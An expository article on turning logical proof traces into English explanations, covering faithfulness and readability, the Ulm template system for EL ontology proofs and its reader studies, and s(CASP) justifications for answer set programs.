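# Explaining automated answers by putting their logical proofs into English

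## How an answer, a proof and an explanation are connected

Some question-answering programs reach their answers by logic. They store facts and rules in a logical language and apply the rules to the facts, step by step, until they reach a conclusion. The sequence or tree of steps is called a derivation, or proof. The facts and rules it starts from are the premises. The premises entail the conclusion, which means that if they are true, the conclusion must be true. Because the program works in separate steps, it can record the premises, rules and intermediate conclusions it used. This record is called the proof trace. Verbalization then rewrites the trace as ordinary sentences.

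A person who gets a bare "yes" from a computer cannot judge it, and the raw trace of the computer's reasoning is seldom much better. Felty and Miller (1987), in *Proof Explanation and Revision*, observed that usually only the experts who had designed a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) could read the proofs it produced. More people can read English, but another program has to produce the English text, which can be wrong or longer than anyone will read. So it matters whether the text is true to the derivation, is readable, and helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

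### One question from start to finish

An invented example shows the whole chain. The reception desk of a research institute wants to know whether Ada may enter the laboratory. The institute's computer stores two rules and two facts, written here in first-order logic, where ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and":

- The badge rule, that all staff have badges: ∀x (Staff(x) → Badge(x))
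- The entry rule, that anyone with a badge and safety training may enter: ∀x (Badge(x) ∧ Trained(x) → MayEnter(x))
- Ada is on the staff: Staff(ada)
- Ada has safety training: Trained(ada)

Formalization, the translation of a question or text into the reasoner's logical language, turns the receptionist's question into the formula MayEnter(ada). The program then looks for a derivation of that formula and finds one with two steps:

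```
Staff(ada)     badge rule
-------------------------
       Badge(ada)            Trained(ada)     entry rule
       -------------------------------------------------
                        MayEnter(ada)
```

Each bar marks a step, with its premises above and its conclusion below. A verbalization program might turn the tree into this text: "Everyone on the staff has a badge. Ada is on the staff, so she has a badge. She also has safety training. Anyone with a badge and safety training may enter the laboratory, so Ada may enter."

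In a competition called the XAI Challenge 2025, teams built systems to answer students' questions about university rules and to support the answers with explanations based on logic (Nguyen, Vo and Nguyen, 2025).

### Where an explained answer can go wrong

A valid proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Although Ada's proof is valid, there are three places where the receptionist can get a wrong answer or misunderstand why a correct answer is correct.

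One is the formalization. Suppose the receptionist had asked whether Ada may enter alone at night. The formula MayEnter(ada) leaves out "alone" and "at night", so the program would correctly answer a different question. Ordinary English makes such slips easy. Warren and Pereira's *An Efficient Easily Adaptable System for Interpreting Natural Language Queries* (1982) describes Chat-80, a program that answered English questions about world geography, and discusses the question of which European country exports no arms to countries in Africa. The question has two readings with the same grammar. On the likelier one, the country sells no arms to any African country; on the other, there are certain African countries to which it sells none. A country that armed Egypt and nobody else in Africa would qualify only on the second reading, and a flawless proof could support either answer. Chat-80 chose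 between such readings using rules of thumb about which words usually govern which. Language models, neural networks trained to continue text, now often do the translating, but the risk remains. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) warn that translation into a formal language can lose meaning, and that these models have trouble capturing logical structure precisely enough.

A premise can also be false. If Ada's safety training expired last month and nobody updated the record, the program still derives that she may enter. Missing premises can also lead to false answers when a program assumes that anything it cannot prove is false. Chat-80, for example, took "There are no rivers in Antarctica" to mean that it could not prove there was a river in Antarctica, so if its database had been missing a river there, it would have confirmed a false statement.

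The last place an error can enter is the wording. Suppose the text says only, "Ada may enter the laboratory. She is on the staff, so she has a badge." It omits Ada's training, so the receptionist may well conclude that a badge is enough and let in a colleague who has a badge but no training. The omission also hides the other kinds of error, because an explanation can expose a false premise only if it states the premise and the reader knows it is false. A receptionist who knows that Ada's training has lapsed can object to the sentence "She also has safety training" if the text includes it.

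### Faithful, complete, readable

An explanation is faithful to a proof if it states only what the proof supports and does not misstate the steps. It is complete if it mentions every premise on which the conclusion depends. The short text about the badge is faithful because the proof supports both of its sentences, but it is incomplete because it leaves out the training and the entry rule. A text of about the same length, "Ada may enter because anyone with a badge may enter", is worse because it gives a rule that the institute does not have.

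A text is faithful to the system if it describes the derivation the system actually used to reach its answer, rather than another valid one. Suppose the institute also admits its safety officer, and Ada holds that post. Two proofs now lead to the same "yes". If the program used the badge but the text gives the post as the reason, the text may be true, but it doesn't show the reader how the program reached its answer. A reader who then removed Ada from the list of safety officers would be puzzled to find the answer unchanged.

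A text is readable if its intended audience can follow it easily and without special training. In *Requirements for Conceptual Representations of Explanations*, Horacek asks for content that is to the point, vocabulary that the audience knows and a suitable level of detail, and notes that too much detail can make an explanation boring or even incomprehensible. Readability therefore tends to conflict with completeness, though less than it would if readers could not fill gaps themselves. Horacek distinguishes leaving something implicit, in the expectation that the audience will infer it, from deciding not to convey it at all. "Ada is on the staff, so she has a badge" does not state the badge rule, but the word "so" lets almost any reader infer it. The sentence also omits the safety training, which a reader could not infer from it. Both omissions make the text incomplete by the strict definition,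 but only omitting the training is likely to mislead anyone.

### From hidden proofs to shorter ones

Early question answering by logic came without explanations. Chat-80 translated a question into a logical formula, reordered the formula to make the search fast, and ran the result as a program in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. To find which countries bordering the Mediterranean border Asian countries, it went through everything that borders the Mediterranean, checked that each candidate was a country, and then went through the candidate's neighbours until it found an Asian country. So for every country in its answer, Chat-80 had found an Asian neighbour that would have explained why the country was included, but it gave the user only the answer. Its designers wanted it to be fast and easy to adapt, and it answered most questions in well under a second from a database covering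 more than 150 countries. A recent system by Sadeddine and Suchanek (2026) also answers questions with a logical reasoner, helped by a neural model that handles differences in phrasing, but it provides a proof tree with each answer.

Turning proofs into text began as a separate line of work, mostly on mathematical proofs. Daniel Chester's 1976 program EXPOUND put the steps of a proof into a linear order and translated them one at a time with templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps to fill. It left out certain kinds of small step or hinted at them. Huang's 1993 paper *The Presentation of Proofs at the Assertion Level* argued that the results were still tedious because the program translated single rules of logic. Even Ada's proof, in which a person sees two steps, takes five at that level. The badge rule covers everyone, so one step applies it to Ada and a second draws the conclusion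 that she has a badge. A third joins badge and training with "and", and two more apply the entry rule in the same way as the badge rule. Huang's method finds stretches of a proof that amount to applying one known fact, such as a definition or theorem, and replaces each stretch with a single step, at what he called the assertion level. In one example, it shortened a proof about groups, a kind of algebraic structure, from 134 lines to 15. The method did poorly on machine-made proofs that mostly worked by contradiction, cutting them by about a third and leaving them still too detailed.

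Other evidence suggests that the larger steps are close to the ones people use. In *Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs*, Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable (1999) studied proofs from Nuprl, a theorem prover whose users build proofs from large steps called tactics. One short proof contained 674 primitive steps beneath its tactics. They asked nine people to rewrite such proofs in English and compared the results with the originals. In 64% of 280 matchings, one tactic step corresponded to exactly one English sentence. The sample was small, and the figure may make the method look better than it is, because the proofs were simple ones about integers from a library that its makers had written to be readable.

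Even at the right step size, a writer has to choose what to mention. Huang's system, PROVERB, could give the reasons for a step and omit the definition that licensed it, or name the definition and omit the reasons. In *Planning Reference Choices for Argumentative Texts*, Huang made this choice depend on whether the reader was likely to still have the omitted item in mind. Fehrer and Horacek (1997), in *Exploiting the Addressee's Inferential Capabilities in Presenting Mathematical Proofs*, complained that proof texts still spelled out too much that readers could more naturally infer. Horacek's method, as Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) summarize it in *Explainable agency*, dropped trivial premises and steps but expanded patterns of reasoning that people find hard, such as reasoning backwards through a rule. For example, if Carl has safety training but may not enter the laboratory, it follows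 from the institute's rules that he is not on the staff. Most people will want the missing link, that Carl cannot have a badge. By 2004 there were also systems that could produce versions of one proof with more or less detail, and Alexoudi, Zinn and Bundy (2004) added their own in *English Summaries of Mathematical Proofs*. Later work on maritime surveillance has applied layered shortening to answers about ships.

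### What a test with readers can measure

Most of this work went into producing the text. In *Towards Generating Effective Explanations of Logical Formulas*, Mayn and van Deemter (2020) wrote that researchers had still paid little attention to whether texts generated from logic were as effective as possible for their users, and called for studies with readers. Such studies exist, but they do not all measure the same thing.

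Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation or how good they judge it to be. Readers in a study by Alexoudi and colleagues found the texts easy to read and close to textbook proofs, but there were too few readers for a representative sample. Comprehension is whether people understand the text. A researcher can test this by asking, for instance, what Ada needed besides a badge. Perleth, Schiller and Glimm applied a model from cognitive psychology to this problem in *Applying a Model of Text Comprehension to Automated Verbalizations of EL Derivations*. In forward prediction, people see an explanation and predict what the system answered. In error detection, they see correct and incorrect answers or steps and say which are wrong.

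Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the next. A receptionist can find the text about Ada pleasant, understand every sentence and correctly predict that the program answered "yes" without suspecting that the training has expired. Forward prediction measures whether readers can predict the system's answer, whether or not that answer is right. To detect an error, readers need something to compare the explanation with, such as knowledge of the expiry date.

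Another example with invented numbers illustrates the gap between trust and accuracy. A reader judges 20 answers, 10 right and 10 wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 10 | 4 | 8 |
| All answers accepted, of 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Answers judged correctly, of 20 | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) |

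A judgement is correct when the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. With explanations, the reader accepts 50% more answers than before, so trust has risen, and a study that measured only trust would report a success. But accuracy has fallen by ten percentage points, because the reader now rejects only two of the wrong answers instead of six.

Accuracy alone can mislead too, because it depends on how often the system is right. Suppose the same reader, with the same habits, judges 100 answers, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, the reader accepts 72 of the right answers and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, judging 78% correctly. With explanations, the reader accepts all 90 right answers but rejects only 2 wrong ones, judging 92% correctly. The explanations reduce error detection by the same amount as before, but overall accuracy rises. To find out whether explanations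 help people catch mistakes, a study has to count accepted right answers and accepted wrong answers separately.

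## Medical ontologies: wording a proof with fixed sentence patterns

A program can write a text like the one about Ada if it has a fixed sentence pattern for each rule of inference and fills in the names. Medicine is a good field for this because much of its terminology already exists in logical form, as ontologies. An ontology is a set of logical statements, called axioms, that define the concepts of a field and how they relate. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) report in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* that SNOMED CT, an ontology of clinical terms, has over 350,000 axioms. A program called a reasoner works out what follows from them. Someone who doubts one of its conclusions can't realistically read them all to find out which ones led to it.

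In 2017 Schiller, Schiller and Glimm presented a program that explains such conclusions in English (*Testing the Adequacy of Automated Explanations of EL Subsumptions*). Earlier work had concentrated on inferences of one or two steps, and they wanted to explain longer ones. Borgwardt's 2026 lecture on the state of the field, *Explaining Description Logic Reasoning*, still cites their program as the example of wording proofs with templates.

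### Three axioms and a conclusion

The program handles EL, a small description logic, with a few extensions. EL has concepts, such as "esophagus", and roles, which are relations such as "is located in". Four symbols are enough to follow the example:

- C ⊑ D means that every C is a D.
- C ≡ D means that C and D cover exactly the same things. It amounts to C ⊑ D and D ⊑ C together.
- C ⊓ D covers the things that are both C and D.
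- ∃r.C covers the things that stand in the relation r to at least one C.

The question is why an esophageal pathology (EP) is a digestive system pathology (DSP). The answer depends on three axioms, in which PC means "pathological condition", E means "esophagus", GTP means "part of the gastrointestinal tract" and loc means "is located in".

| Name | Axiom | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Esophageal definition | EP ≡ PC ⊓ ∃loc.E | An esophageal pathology is, by definition, a pathological condition in the esophagus. |
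| Esophagus axiom | E ⊑ GTP | The esophagus is a part of the gastrointestinal tract. |
| Digestive definition | DSP ≡ PC ⊓ ∃loc.GTP | A digestive system pathology is, by definition, a pathological condition in some part of the gastrointestinal tract. |

Proving the conclusion, EP ⊑ DSP, requires only one direction of each definition. The proof uses the esophageal definition to show that every esophageal pathology is a pathological condition in the esophagus. It uses the digestive definition in the reverse direction, to show that every pathological condition in a part of the tract is a digestive system pathology.

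The English implies more than the logic does. GTP is a single concept name, spelled NAMEDGITractBodyPart in the ontology, which the program replaced with the readable label "part of the gastrointestinal tract." A person who reads that label will assume that the lining of the esophagus, being part of the esophagus, is also part of the tract. The reasoner cannot derive this from these axioms because it treats the name as a single unit with no internal structure.

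### Two programs, one proof

The Ulm system first uses an ordinary reasoner, such as FaCT++ or HermiT, to find a justification, which is a set of axioms that entails the conclusion and has no smaller subset that also entails it. The three axioms above form a justification, since the conclusion no longer follows if any one of them is missing. As Yang and colleagues point out, a conclusion can have several justifications.

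A black-box algorithm can find a justification by using the reasoner only to check whether a given set of axioms entails the conclusion. In *Towards Reusable Explanation Services in Protege*, Kazakov, Klinov and Stupnikov describe a tool that uses such an algorithm in Protégé, a widely used ontology editor. One simple algorithm of this kind removes axioms one at a time and puts an axiom back only if the conclusion no longer follows without it.

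For three axioms, a bare list might be explanation enough. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reasoning Results for OWL Ontologies with EVEE*, argue that people may need the intermediate steps when a justification is very large or the logic is more expressive. The Ulm system therefore passes the justification to another program, which applies inference rules until it has a proof. This program would be too slow on a large ontology, so it searches only among the axioms of the justification. For the example it finds this tree, with the rules under plain names:

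```
                        EP ≡ PC ⊓ ∃loc.E
                        ---------------- unpack
EP ≡ PC ⊓ ∃loc.E          EP ⊑ ∃loc.E     E ⊑ GTP
---------------- unpack -------------------------- widen
    EP ⊑ PC                   EP ⊑ ∃loc.GTP
    ---------------------------------------- join
              EP ⊑ PC ⊓ ∃loc.GTP      DSP ≡ PC ⊓ ∃loc.GTP
              ------------------------------------------- match
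                               EP ⊑ DSP
```

"Unpack" takes one part out of a definition. The proof uses it twice, to get "an esophageal pathology is a pathological condition" and "an esophageal pathology is located in the esophagus". "Widen" replaces the esophagus with something more general, since anything located in the esophagus is located in a part of the gastrointestinal tract. "Join" combines the two facts about esophageal pathologies. The result matches the definition of a digestive system pathology word for word, so "match" can conclude that an esophageal pathology is a digestive system pathology.

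This proof is valid, but even a perfect English version of the tree would not describe how the first reasoner reached the conclusion. FaCT++ and HermiT use the tableau method, which looks for a counterexample. They assume that something is an esophageal pathology and not a digestive system pathology, work out what else would have to be true of it, and reach a contradiction.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to do. A reader who thinks the conclusion is medically wrong can use the text to look for the mistake, because a false conclusion means that at least one axiom in the justification is false. But correcting that axiom may not remove the conclusion, since the ontology may contain another justification for it. The text cannot help a reader who wants to know how the reasoner works or why it is slow.

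A language model could in principle do both programs' jobs. Yang and colleagues gave models a conclusion and a set of EL axioms and asked them to pick out the axioms needed to prove it, strip those down to the relevant parts and write a proof. Performance fell by up to 47% when the input contained a lot of irrelevant material. The best models they tested, including OpenAI's o4-mini, date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But a reasoner already picks out the axioms reliably, and that is the step a reader of the finished text is least able to check.

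### The same axioms, other proofs

A justification does not determine the proof. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of EL Proofs*, compared three calculi, or sets of inference rules, for logics of the EL family. They call them Textbook, Elk and Envelope. Their example concerns DL25, a workshop in the DL series on description logic, and has six axioms:

- An author of a full paper at DL25 is a DL25 author.
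- A DL25 author has a workshop paper at DL25.
- Anyone with a workshop paper at an event has a paper at it.
- Anyone with a paper at an event contributes to it.
- DL25 is a DL event.
- Anyone who contributes to a DL event is a member of the description-logic community.

All three calculi prove from these axioms that an author of a full paper at DL25 is a member of the community. Envelope's proof is a single chain of small steps. The author has a workshop paper at DL25, so has a paper there, so contributes to DL25, and so is a member. Textbook's proof first establishes separately that the author has a workshop paper at DL25 and that having a workshop paper at an event means contributing to it. It then reaches the conclusion in one large step with four premises. Elk's proof includes an extra intermediate statement, that the author contributes to a DL event.

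| | Textbook | Elk | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (statements in the tree) | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Depth (steps on the longest branch) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cutwidth | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Cutwidth indicates how many statements a reader has to keep in mind at once when reading the proof line by line in the best possible order. It is probably the most relevant of these measures for a text, because a text has to present the proof tree as a single sequence.

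Alrabbaa and colleagues then ran the calculi on 1,573 reasoning tasks from real ontologies. Textbook's proofs were shallower than Elk's in 1,503 tasks but had a higher cutwidth in 1,486. Elk's steps were simpler than Textbook's in 1,062 tasks, by a measure that other researchers had checked against human performance. These results favour Elk for prose, and Textbook for tree diagrams that have to fit on a screen. Later studies examined whether people do better with diagrams or text.

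The comparison's other argument for Elk, that its proofs are smaller, holds only against Envelope. Alrabbaa and colleagues found that Elk's proof was smaller than Envelope's in 1,025 tasks and larger in 27, but smaller than Textbook's in 584 and larger in 607. The software recorded only one proof per conclusion, even where a calculus allowed several. Textbook's rules also permit proofs that are more linear, so some of the difference in shape may come from the software.

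The Ulm system takes several rules from Elk and adds its own. Its designers' choice of rules therefore determines which argument the program puts into English.

### Choosing a sentence for each step

The program puts the steps in order by a post-order traversal of the tree. This means that it deals with everything above a bar before it gives the conclusion below, and that it takes the premises of each rule in a fixed order. Then it turns each step into text with a pattern. (The templates at the Bank of Italy, by contrast, can cover a whole group of rules.)

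Most rules have several patterns, because a premise that has just appeared in the text should not appear again. "Widen" has four. Filled in for the example, with "…" for the conclusion that an esophageal pathology is located in a part of the gastrointestinal tract, they are:

| What the text still has to mention | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|
| Both premises | An esophageal pathology is located in the esophagus, which is a part of the gastrointestinal tract. Therefore, … |
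| Only the location in the esophagus | An esophageal pathology is located in the esophagus, thus … |
| Only the esophagus axiom | The esophagus is a part of the gastrointestinal tract, thus … |
| Neither premise | Therefore, … |

In the example, the traversal starts with the "unpack" step at the left of the tree. Its pattern gives the whole esophageal definition as a sentence and does not spell out the part that the step extracts. The other "unpack" step would produce the same sentence, so the program drops it. For the "widen" step, the text has just stated the location in the esophagus and only the esophagus axiom remains to be stated, so the program uses the third pattern in the table. For "join", one of the two facts was stated recently and the other was not, so the program repeats the older one in a "since" clause. The "match" step adds the digestive definition and the conclusion.

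A condensed version of the result reads: "An esophageal pathology is defined as a pathological condition in the esophagus. This organ is a part of the gastrointestinal tract, thus the pathology is in a part of that tract. Furthermore, since it is a pathological condition, it is a pathological condition in a part of that tract. A digestive system pathology is defined as exactly such a condition. Thus, an esophageal pathology is a digestive system pathology." The original repeats every term in full instead of using pronouns. It is stiff, but a reader who knows no logic can follow it.

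### Shortening the text

Schiller and colleagues shorten their explanations in three ways. One is to use compound rules, each of which replaces two or more simpler rules. Without the compound rule "Match", for example, the program would first have to derive a one-way statement from the digestive definition and then chain that statement to the previous result. Compound rules are not logically necessary, and their only purpose is to shorten proofs.

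Another way is to leave out steps that seem trivial. Few readers need to be told, for example, that a pathological condition in the esophagus is a pathological condition. The program treats a step as obvious based on the rule it uses, regardless of the reader or subject. EVEE, the set of Protégé tools from 2024, instead lets users mark the terms they know and leaves out the proof of any statement that contains only those terms.

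Finally, the patterns avoid repeating terms. An earlier system by Nguyen, Power and others labelled its statements with letters and then stated that (c) followed from (a) and (b). For a chain from A to B to C, it had to name B twice, while the Ulm pattern can name it once.

The published example exists in both a long and a short version:

| Content | Long text | Short text |
|---|---|---|
| Esophageal definition | full sentence | same sentence |
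| First part of the definition | "Hence, an esophageal pathology is a pathological condition." | no separate sentence |
| Second part of the definition | "Additionally, an esophageal pathology is located in the esophagus." | no separate sentence |
| Esophagus axiom and what follows from it | full sentence | same sentence |
| The two facts joined | full sentence | same sentence |
| Digestive definition | begins "According to the definition of" | begins "A digestive system pathology is" |
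| Conclusion | begins "Thus, we have established that" | begins "Thus" |

The long text has 120 words in seven sentences, one for each basic step. The short text has 90 words in five sentences. Both are complete, because each includes all three axioms. The short text also keeps most of the intermediate reasoning. The "since" clause still states that an esophageal pathology is a pathological condition, and the opening definition gives the location in the esophagus. But the short text is only a quarter shorter, and the phrase "part of the gastrointestinal tract" occurs four times in each version.

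### A definition that lost its second half

The short text that participants in the experiment read contained a mistake. The program wrote that a digestive system pathology "is" a pathological condition in a part of the gastrointestinal tract, when it should have written "is defined as". The axiom is an equivalence, but the sentence, taken literally, says only that every digestive system pathology is such a condition. The proof needs the converse, that every such condition is a digestive system pathology. An argument of the same form would conclude that a dog is a cat because both are animals with fur.

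The proof behind the text is valid, and every sentence before the final "thus" is true, as is the conclusion. But the text words the last step as a fallacy, so it is not faithful to the proof. The long version avoids this problem because its sentence runs in the right direction, from the pathological condition to the digestive system pathology. Shortening the text introduced the mistake here, because the compound rule needed a new sentence pattern and that pattern was wrong.

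Schiller and colleagues noticed the fault during the experiment and corrected the pattern. The wording is easy to get wrong because in everyday English "a widow is a woman whose husband has died" works as a definition. An example in the follow-up study by Perleth and colleagues has the same fault. It explains why a bursa, a small sac in the body, is a hollow body structure, and it introduces the definition of that term with a plain "is".

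Printing only the direction that the proof uses, as the long text does, would be safer. Yang and colleagues made this one of the tasks for their language models and called it simplification. When a proof needs one half of an equivalence axiom, the model should write down that half.

### Seven readers

The experiment had seven participants, all current or former members of Ulm University who had not worked on the program. All had experience in computer science, and three also had experience in mathematics or formal logic. Schiller and colleagues divided them at random into a group of three and a group of four. Each person read four explanations in a long version and four in a short version, with the versions swapped between the groups. The explanations came from existing ontologies on subjects such as anatomy, chemistry and geology. Before each explanation, participants saw the axioms and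 the conclusion in English.

Seven readers judged whether each of eight explanations was logically correct. In two of the explanations, the experimenters had replaced one occurrence of a class name with a name that did not appear in the axioms. Readers rejected these corrupted texts in 13 of 14 judgements, and they accepted most of the unaltered texts.

This shows only that the participants read carefully; the experimenters did not intend it to show that they followed the reasoning. If "stomach" turned up in the explanation about the esophagus, a reader could catch it by comparing the words with the list of axioms, without following the inferences. A test of reasoning would have to keep the vocabulary and break a step, for example by reversing a premise. The faulty pattern did this by accident, and only one participant noticed. The others may have missed the gap or read the sentence as the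 definition it was supposed to be. Either way, the expected answer was "correct", even though the text, read strictly, contained an invalid step.

Participants also rated the texts on a seven-point scale. They mostly found the reasoning easy enough to follow and the writing acceptable. They disagreed, though not strongly, about whether the texts should be shorter or skip obvious steps. Each version of a text had only three or four readers, too few to establish whether shortening helps, and the study was presented as a trial run for a larger one.

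The choice of texts also limits the results. The experimenters picked explanations at random from a pool that excluded axioms at odds with common sense. They had found quite a few errors in the ontologies. In some cases, for instance, the axioms implied that a concept could have no members, although it has members in the real world. A reasoner then concludes that this concept falls under every other concept. Removing such cases makes sense in a test of readability, but the experiment therefore doesn't show whether the texts help people find a false axiom, which is one of the main reasons to ask for an explanation of an ontology.

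### Hard steps and the order of sentences

People find some steps much harder to accept than others, even when the wording is plain. Schiller and colleagues report on an earlier experiment by Nguyen, Power and others, who showed people single inferences in English and asked whether they were correct. Acceptance varied greatly from rule to rule. The experimenters gave each rule a "facility index", the share of people who judged it correctly, and multiplied the indices to predict how people would do on two steps in a row. If 90% of people get one rule right and 60% another, the prediction for both is 54%. The predictions correlated with people's actual performance on two-step inferences, but the experimenters did not test longer ones.

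If the multiplication held for long proofs, fewer than half of readers would reach the right judgement after seven steps with an index of 90% each. In that case, the program should concentrate its explanations on the hard rules. It currently hides steps that its designers considered trivial, which is a reasonable guess, but the measured indices would be a better basis for deciding what to hide.

In 2018 Perleth and colleagues in the Ulm group studied the order of the sentences. They used Kintsch and van Dijk's model of reading, in which a text consists of small propositions and each new one must share an element with an earlier one. Readers keep only a few propositions in short-term memory, four in the Ulm version. If a new sentence connects with none of these, the reader has to search long-term memory, which takes effort. If it connects with nothing earlier, the text is incoherent.

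The post-order traversal can cause such breaks. Suppose a text has to show that a whale is an animal, using the axiom that a whale is a mammal and a longer proof that a mammal is an animal. The program gives the whole proof about mammals before mentioning that a whale is a mammal, so the reader doesn't know until then why mammals are relevant. Putting "A whale is a mammal" before the proof about mammals fixes this. In other cases the program can restructure the proof by adding a step.

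To find out whether this helps, Perleth and colleagues took explanations of five to seven steps from Galen, a medical ontology, and made coherent and incoherent versions of each, with and without a deliberate error. Participants judged whether each step followed and located any error. The analysis used answers from 17 people. It left out one of the four explanations because of a preparation mistake, as well as answers that put the error in the wrong place. For the other three explanations, readers judged 16 of 23 coherent texts and 15 of 24 incoherent ones correctly. Only one explanation seemed to benefit from the coherent order, and readers did not find the coherent versions easier to understand.

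With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The low overall accuracy is more notable. Readers were right in 31 of 47 judgements (66%), compared with about 50% for guessing and near-perfect detection of swapped names a year earlier. The published counts combine texts with and without errors, so it is unclear whether people missed errors or rejected sound explanations. Most participants were not native English speakers, and the task was evidently hard, since 24 of the 42 people who started the survey never finished it.

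## Logic programs: turning the search for an answer into an English argument

The Ulm program explains conclusions that another program has already reached. A logic program can both reach a conclusion and explain it, because it finds an answer by deriving it. It starts from the question, finds a rule whose conclusion matches, and tries to establish that rule's conditions in the same way until it reaches facts. If it records the rules that worked, the record is a proof of the answer.

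Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) showed in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* how the s(CASP) system can keep this record and print it in English. s(CASP) runs answer set programs, a kind of logic program suited to rules with exceptions. A program of this kind can have several consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets.

### Bob's evenings

One of their examples is a program about a man named Bob:

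```
opera(D) :- not home(D).      (opera rule)
home(D)  :- not opera(D).     (home rule)
home(monday).                 (Monday fact)
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and D stands for any day. The word `not` is default negation: `not home(D)` holds if the program cannot derive `home(D)`. So Bob goes to the opera if nothing shows that he is at home, and he stays at home if nothing shows that he is at the opera. He is at home on Mondays, but the rules leave the choice open for the other six days, which gives 2⁶ = 64 answer sets. The widely used solver clingo lists all 64.

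The query `?- opera(A)` asks on which days A Bob goes to the opera. By the opera rule, s(CASP) has to establish `not home(A)`. It does this with a "dual" rule, which its compiler works out in advance from everything that could put Bob at home:

```
home(D)      if and only if   not opera(D)  or   D = monday
not home(D)  if and only if   opera(D)      and  D ≠ monday
```

The second line is the negation of the first. Its first condition, `opera(A)`, is the question that started the search, so the search has gone round in a circle. It passed through two negations on the way. When the number is even, s(CASP) accepts the repeated claim as an assumption. An odd number would mean that a claim holds only if it doesn't, and that line of search fails. The remaining condition excludes Monday, so the answer is any day except Monday. In slightly simplified notation, the justification tree is:

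```
opera(A), with A ≠ monday
    not home(A)
        the home rule does not apply
            opera(A), assumed
        the Monday fact does not apply
            A ≠ monday
```

s(CASP) can translate the tree with generic patterns, but a programmer can also attach a phrase to each predicate (a predicate is a name such as `opera` that stands for a property or relation):

```
#pred opera(D) :: 'Bob goes to the opera on @(D:day)'.
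```

The mark beginning with @ is a placeholder for the day. The table gives both versions, with "…" replacing the repeated condition about Monday. In the full text, "because" links each line to the lines that support it.

| Line of the tree | Generic English | English with attached phrases |
|---|---|---|
| opera(A) | 'opera' holds (for A), with A not equal monday | Bob goes to the opera on a day A not equal monday |
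| not home(A) | there is no evidence that 'home' holds (for A), … | Bob does not stay at home on A … |
| the home rule does not apply | 'rule 1' holds (for A) | the same |
| opera(A), assumed | it is assumed that 'opera' holds (for A), … | it is assumed that Bob goes to the opera … |
| the Monday fact does not apply | 'rule 2' holds (for A) | the same |
| A ≠ monday | A is not equal monday | the same |

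The attached phrases read better but are less accurate, because they replace "there is no evidence that" with "does not". The lines about rules are confusing in both versions, because "'rule 1' holds" refers to the dual rule and means that the home rule fails.

A larger problem is that the program allows Bob to go to the opera on Tuesday but doesn't entail that he does. The query `?- home(tuesday)` would also succeed, through the same kind of circle, and s(CASP) would print a just as confidently worded explanation of why Bob stays at home. The only sign in the text that the conclusion isn't entailed is the word "assumed", four lines down.

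### Why a negative claim takes more words

One successful rule is enough to prove a positive claim. To prove a negative one, s(CASP) has to show that every rule for the claim fails, and each failure needs a reason, which may be another negative claim.

Constraints, which are rules that forbid a combination, add more of these. In a second version of the example, a friend brings her baby on Tuesday, and `:- baby(D), opera(D)` rules out the opera on any day when the baby is there. The answer is now any day except Monday and Tuesday. To justify it, s(CASP) must show that no day breaks the constraint, and this check takes up more of the tree than the reasoning about Bob's evening does.

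The effect is easy to see in a realistic program that Arias and colleagues used, which recommends treatments for chronic heart failure and encodes nearly 80 pages of medical rules. For one patient, the English justification for choosing ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug, runs to 25 lines. Eight of those lines are statements that there is no evidence of something. For example, there is no evidence of a danger in taking the drug, because there is no evidence that the patient has a history of angioedema (a kind of swelling), is pregnant or is planning a pregnancy.

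These lines are tedious, but a doctor needs them because if nobody has asked the patient about pregnancy, the program treats the gap in the record as a reason to go ahead. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026) includes a similar rule for drones, by which a dock is safe if the program cannot show that it is unsafe. Writing "there is no evidence that the dock is unsafe" instead of "the dock is safe" prompts an operator to wonder whether anyone has looked.

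Some tools leave out negative reasons. Arias and colleagues reproduce part of the heart-failure justification from xclingo, an explanation tool for clingo, and its six lines don't mention pregnancy. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) gives a smaller example, a program in which a donkey's owner sells an old donkey unless it is a musician. To explain why a particular donkey was sold, xclingo lists only that it is a donkey and that it is old. Both reasons are true, but the explanation leaves out the exception for musicians.

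### What a programmer can hide

s(CASP) leaves the choice to the programmer. The short setting prints only selected predicates, the middle one prints all the predicates the programmer defined, and the long one prints everything, including the compiler's auxiliary rules. At the two shorter settings, a separate option adds the default-negated claims. Without it, the doctor loses the line about pregnancy. When a claim comes up again, s(CASP) marks it as already justified and does not repeat the argument, which shortens the text without hiding a premise.

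In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested whether hiding details helps readers, using explanations based on xclingo's output. The 99 participants saw two explained examples of, for example, a slow-growing cactus, and then classified six new cacti without explanations. Some read the full explanation. For others, the experimenters removed conditions that made no difference among the examples, merged alternatives with the same effect (as in "water or mud"), or did both.

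People who read merged explanations classified more cases correctly than people who read full ones, but the overall effect on accuracy only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Removal alone had no clear effect on accuracy. Removal combined with merging made people faster. The task was to learn a rule from correct explanations, so the result doesn't show that readers of shortened texts would notice a wrong answer. Because xclingo doesn't explain default negation, the experimenters wrote their one negative condition in another form, so the "no evidence" lines still need to be tested separately.

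### Faithful to the search, at little cost

xclingo works from an answer set that a solver has already found. So does the newer tool xASP2, which Alviano, Trieu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Explanations for Answer Set Programming*. It takes the finished answer set, looks for the smallest set of claims that it must assume to be false, and builds an argument from those assumptions and the facts. The argument is valid, but like the Ulm program's proofs, it need not follow the solver's route. The s(CASP) tree is the successful branch of the search, so it is faithful to the system.

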